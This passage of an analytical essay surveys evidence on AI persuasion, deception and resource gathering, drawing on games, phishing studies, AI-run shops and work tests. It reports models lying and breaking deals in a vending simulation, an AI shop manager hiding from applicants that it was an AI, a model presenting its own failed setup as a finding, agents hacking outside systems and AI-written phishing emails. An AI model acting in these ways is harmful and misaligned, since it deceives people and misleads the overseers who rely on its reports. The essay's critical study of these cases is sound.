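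At first, the models were too passive. 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders kept units where they were. A prompt that mildly encouraged attack lowered the share to 45.8%, and one that demanded aggression lowered it to 24.1%. Similar changes raised Devstral-Small's record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that prompting for aggression also turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 played well without it.

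Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little text about Diplomacy strategy. Training to be agreeable may also have contributed, both here and to GPT-4o's generous offers in the chip game. Either way, the models could play much better with prompting than without it, but people had to watch them lose to learn how to improve their play.

Exchanging messages didn't clearly help o3, the better strategist. Without messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points and no longer statistically significant. The researchers wonder whether friendly relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. But the drop may well be noise, because the reported significance levels imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points for the two leads, which makes the drop smaller than its own standard error.

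The researchers also tested persuasion directly by having various models play Turkey in a position where every other country regarded it as an enemy. The models had to try to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best ordinary strategy, and it changed attitudes more than twice as much.

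This result is nearly the reverse of the political experiments, in which giving people information worked well. Reasoning may have failed here because a country at war has grounds to distrust an enemy's arguments. But the targets were all copies of Mistral-Small, and a person would be very unlikely to become an ally because a message claimed to come from an administrator. How well current models would negotiate against experienced human players is still unclear.

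Specialized training still helps with strategy. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time. The model outperformed Cicero using 1.5% of the training data Cicero required. They attribute this efficiency to the model's pretrained knowledge. This suggests that learning from text makes strategy much easier for a model to learn, but that the model still needs practice to play well.

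### Hidden-role games

In games such as Werewolf and Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) uses a typical version with two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a witch and a seer. The players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. A werewolf has to lie consistently, and the villagers have to use what people say and how they vote to work out who is lying.

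Models seem to be better at lying than at detecting lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the similar game Among Us, notes that reasoning models often excel at producing deception but lag at detecting it. Earlier studies found the same imbalance in Werewolf and other hidden-role games. This fits the idea that tasks made of writing are easier for models. A false alibi is a piece of text, but detecting one requires comparing several players' accounts with what they could have known. The imbalance also resembles o3's failure to uncover hidden preferences in MindGames.

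But the imbalance doesn't show that models can fool people. When all the players are models, every successful lie is also a failure of detection, so weak detectors can make ordinary liars look skilled. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes the related point that ratings from games among models can't be compared with human ability. It describes an earlier study that mixed people and AI players in the same games, but criticises its strict turn-taking. This may have favoured the AI, because in a normal conversation people interrupt, and a player who is slow to answer an accusation looks guilty.

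These games therefore give weaker evidence than Diplomacy about what models can do to people. To find out whether text alone teaches deception well enough, researchers would need to have current models play free-flowing games with experienced players, then compare those that had practised the games against those that had not.

### Scam messages

Scam emails most closely resemble the persuasion experiments, because their success depends mostly on a single piece of writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared emails designed to get 101 participants to click a link.

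| Emails | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

AI's emails clearly did better than the control emails. The tie with human experts is less certain. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 25 people, and the true difference could be more than 20 points in either direction. The models are two years old, and newer ones may do better.

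Human help added almost nothing, so unlike in the negotiation tournament, the AI didn't need a person to supply the strategy. The automated system also drew on public information about the recipients, so the result didn't come only from knowledge learned from text. AI's main advantage here may be cost, since the researchers expect it to write to large audiences far more cheaply than experts could.

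Scams also avoid part of the problem of reach. Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms started conversations with only about 1% of recipients, while more than half of the people who received AI-written emails in this study clicked. The study's participants had volunteered for research, which may have made them less suspicious than usual, and clicking takes much less effort than starting a conversation. Clicking is also only the first step in a fraud. Taking someone's savings may require days of contact, and at each step the person has more to lose and more chances to check the story. A good first email is weak evidence that an AI could manage that.

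## Running organisations and gaining resources or access

Running a shop is daily work, unlike a conversation about policy that ends in a quarter of an hour. It involves ordering stock, keeping track of promises and noticing when customers lie, so it lacks most of the conditions that may make persuasion easy for a language model. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that looks for ways AI systems fail, have put AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses. The trials are small, but unlike a single chat, they can show whether a model keeps what it gains.

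### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. It chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Claudius was good at finding unusual products, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop like this.

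The second phase, reported in December 2025, went better, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with a customer database, a web browser, a record of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. As in the negotiation experiments, people had to find the weakness and supply the routine that fixed it. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better model.

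Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount had cost only part of it. Seymour refused over a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Seymour's management. Seymour was a poor check on Claudius because the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

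### Persuading and resisting persuasion

Staff could still talk the improved agents into bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported thefts, Claudius offered them work as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the CEO, staff convinced Claudius that one of them, Mihir, had been elected CEO. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

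For part of this phase, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' comparison of political chatbots. So the same model could be very persuasive and still be easy to talk into a bad deal. A persuader has to produce reasons, while a shopkeeper has to check other people's, often against facts that aren't in the conversation. Models playing hidden-role games showed a similar imbalance between telling lies and detecting them.

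Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius may have known enough to spot a bad deal but not been inclined to use that knowledge. For example, Claude could presumably have described the onion law, a popular piece of trivia, if someone had asked. Different training or stricter instructions might then fix much of the weakness. Until they do, an agent that gains money through persuasion may lose it to someone who tells it a convincing story.

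### Rivals in a simulated market

Newer models have taken more advantage of others, at least when the others are AI. Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and has to handle pricing, daily fees, delays and suppliers who try to cheat it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as a test of whether an agent can stay coherent and run a business profitably over a long period.

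In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines in a competitive version of the simulation and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers.

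Retail Systems says that Opus won only by lying and breaking deals. That may be right, but a contest among three models can't establish it. GPT-5.6 Sol also broke its word and did not win, and Opus may have been better at choosing stock or setting prices. Rerunning the contest with an instruction to keep all agreements would show how much the dishonesty helped. Dishonesty also carried fewer penalties in the simulation than it would in a real market. Agreements to fix prices are generally illegal, and a real supplier that catches a customer lying can demand payment in advance or stop selling to it.

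### An AI that hires people

In April 2026, Andon Labs tried having an AI agent called Luna run a real shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, then gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and recruited staff. Luna advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone for 5 to 15 minutes, and offered some of them work after one call. It hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026).

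Luna needed little persuasion to get people to work for it, because it could offer wages. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so Luna's authority over them comes from the company's money and contracts. An agent can also buy physical labour by the task. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines whose AI agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to restock them. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because it expected that telling them would put off good candidates. Luna may have been right, since people in the group bargaining experiment offered worse terms to partners labelled as AI.

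Having authority didn't make Luna an effective manager. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Another employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

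Luna hired people and filled a shop from one general instruction, so The Next Web goes too far when it argues that every important decision has followed a human prompt. But the dismissal does show that an agent can write a sensible rule and fail to apply it for months. Luna also lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

The store's only goal was to make a profit, and it had not made one by August. In *On Running a Real Business*, an essay in Luna's voice from the 13th day of trading, Luna had explained that novelty brings customers in once and that quality has to bring them back. In June, two psychiatrists tried to buy mugs, but Luna was offline and the employee there had no authority to take payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. Five months after the launch, a reporter from the news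 site SFGATE found no customers and a shop that was losing money quickly. Many new shops fail under human owners too, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit, so the losses are weak evidence that a person would have done better. The contrast between the essay and the shop is more informative, because the simulated market and MindGames showed the same gap between describing a strategy and carrying it out.

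An AI-run café in Stockholm had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks under an agent called Mona, which also had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Two weeks is too short to tell whether its early success came from good management or from curiosity about a café run by AI.

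### Work to a professional standard

Luna and Claudius ran on models that are now behind the best ones. The most relevant evidence on current models comes from Epoch AI, which tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of these requirements on average.

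Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who planned the next experiment around that finding would have wasted that work too.

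The second round appeared three weeks later in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in a manager.

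Long projects are harder partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step project without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A good manager does much better by noticing and repairing mistakes, which was Luna's weakest skill.

Some models can meet the standard on some tasks, though. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and by July 2026 Fable 5 managed 15.8%. Better supporting software accounts for some of that rise, and Fable 5 is no longer the newest model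 in its family. Clients would still have had to reject most of its work, but a sixfold improvement is a good reason not to treat any of these failures as permanent.

### Delegation

Persuasion isn't necessary if people want to hand work over. An AI that does a job cheaply and well will be given more to do, and with it some control over how the job gets done. People don't have to wait for a reliable system either. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes by hand, checking the AI's attempt takes *c* minutes, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If a person redoes every failure from scratch, using the AI takes

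*c* + (1 − *p*)*t*

minutes on average. This saves time whenever *c* is less than *pt*. With a 60% success rate, an hour's work on a chart that someone can check in 5 minutes falls to 5 + 0.4 × 60, or 29 minutes. A research plan that takes 45 minutes to check would rise to 69 minutes, so nobody should delegate it at that success rate.

Epoch's own practice fits this pattern. It removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. People still do the harder research tasks. This is one small task at one organisation, but it is real delegation that followed a measurement of quality and didn't require the model to persuade anyone.

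An AI gains very little power when a user asks it to draw a chart, but it gains more when the delegated task requires wide permissions. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to update customer records, fill in online forms and organise a calendar, and a user who wants this help has to give it access to those systems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so it is useful but far from reliable. The Next Web mentions an agent in Australia that removed a person from a gym's waiting list because the booking software allowed it to.

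An owner can usually take delegated authority back, as Anthropic did when it restored Seymour as CEO after the mix-up with Mihir. That gets harder if the people who used to do the work have left or nobody checks the results any more. A system could become hard to remove this way without trying to convince anyone to keep it. Neither Epoch nor Andon Labs was close to this, since both still had people reviewing what the AI did.

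### Access and money without persuasion

Agents described in sources such as *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* broke into outside computer systems in 2026, which shows that agents can use technical skill to gain access without persuading anyone. Persuasion experiments can't measure this risk, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw doesn't need a person's permission. A model that is poor at conversation could still be dangerous if it were good enough at finding flaws in code.

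Agents can also use money to build more capable AI models. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a test in which agents have 12 hours and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing power or data as they build an AI model for each of 21 tasks. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more to spend. In 28% of attempts, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. The sums were tiny, and the researchers supplied them. Still, the agents used their resources productively through technical work, which Luna didn't manage with $100,000 and a shop. But the FrontierML agents had a clearly defined goal, a short deadline and no customers.

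### One ability or several

Better models tend to be better at most tasks, which suggests a general ability. GPT-5 bargained and did arithmetic better than earlier models, and stronger agents got better prices in Project Deal and made better use of money in FrontierML. All these tasks require a model to follow instructions, keep track of facts and predict the results of an action. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. If progress in one area usually comes with progress in others, a very persuasive model is probably good at many other things.

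But models with similar general scores can differ widely on particular tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra led overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields but was poor at software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but his definition of that work leaves out dealing with other people.

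The abilities have also improved at different rates. Success on freelance projects rose sixfold in under a year, while the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 provided no evidence that newer models were much more persuasive. This is evidence against a single ability driving both, but it is not decisive. There may be a limit to how far people will change their minds in one conversation, and a model that had already reached it would show no gain in persuasion however much its underlying ability improved.

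Models can have both a general ability and separate skills. Suppose that, across many models, persuasion and business skill each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so persuasion scores would account for about 41% of the variation in business skill. Among models of equal general ability, persuasion scores wouldn't help predict business skill. Comparing old models with new ones would therefore make persuasion look like a sign of business skill even if general ability were their only connection. None of the trials above measured both skills in the same set of models, so they can't show whether the two are connected in any other way.

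How far a strong skill takes a model also depends on how it tries to gain resources or access. Breaking into a computer system may require only technical skill, and only one attempt has to work, so a model that is bad at persuasion could still succeed. Running a business requires buying, selling, managing people and refusing bad offers every day, and failure at any of these can ruin it. Claudius could find almost any product its customers wanted, but its shop still lost money as long as customers could talk down the price.
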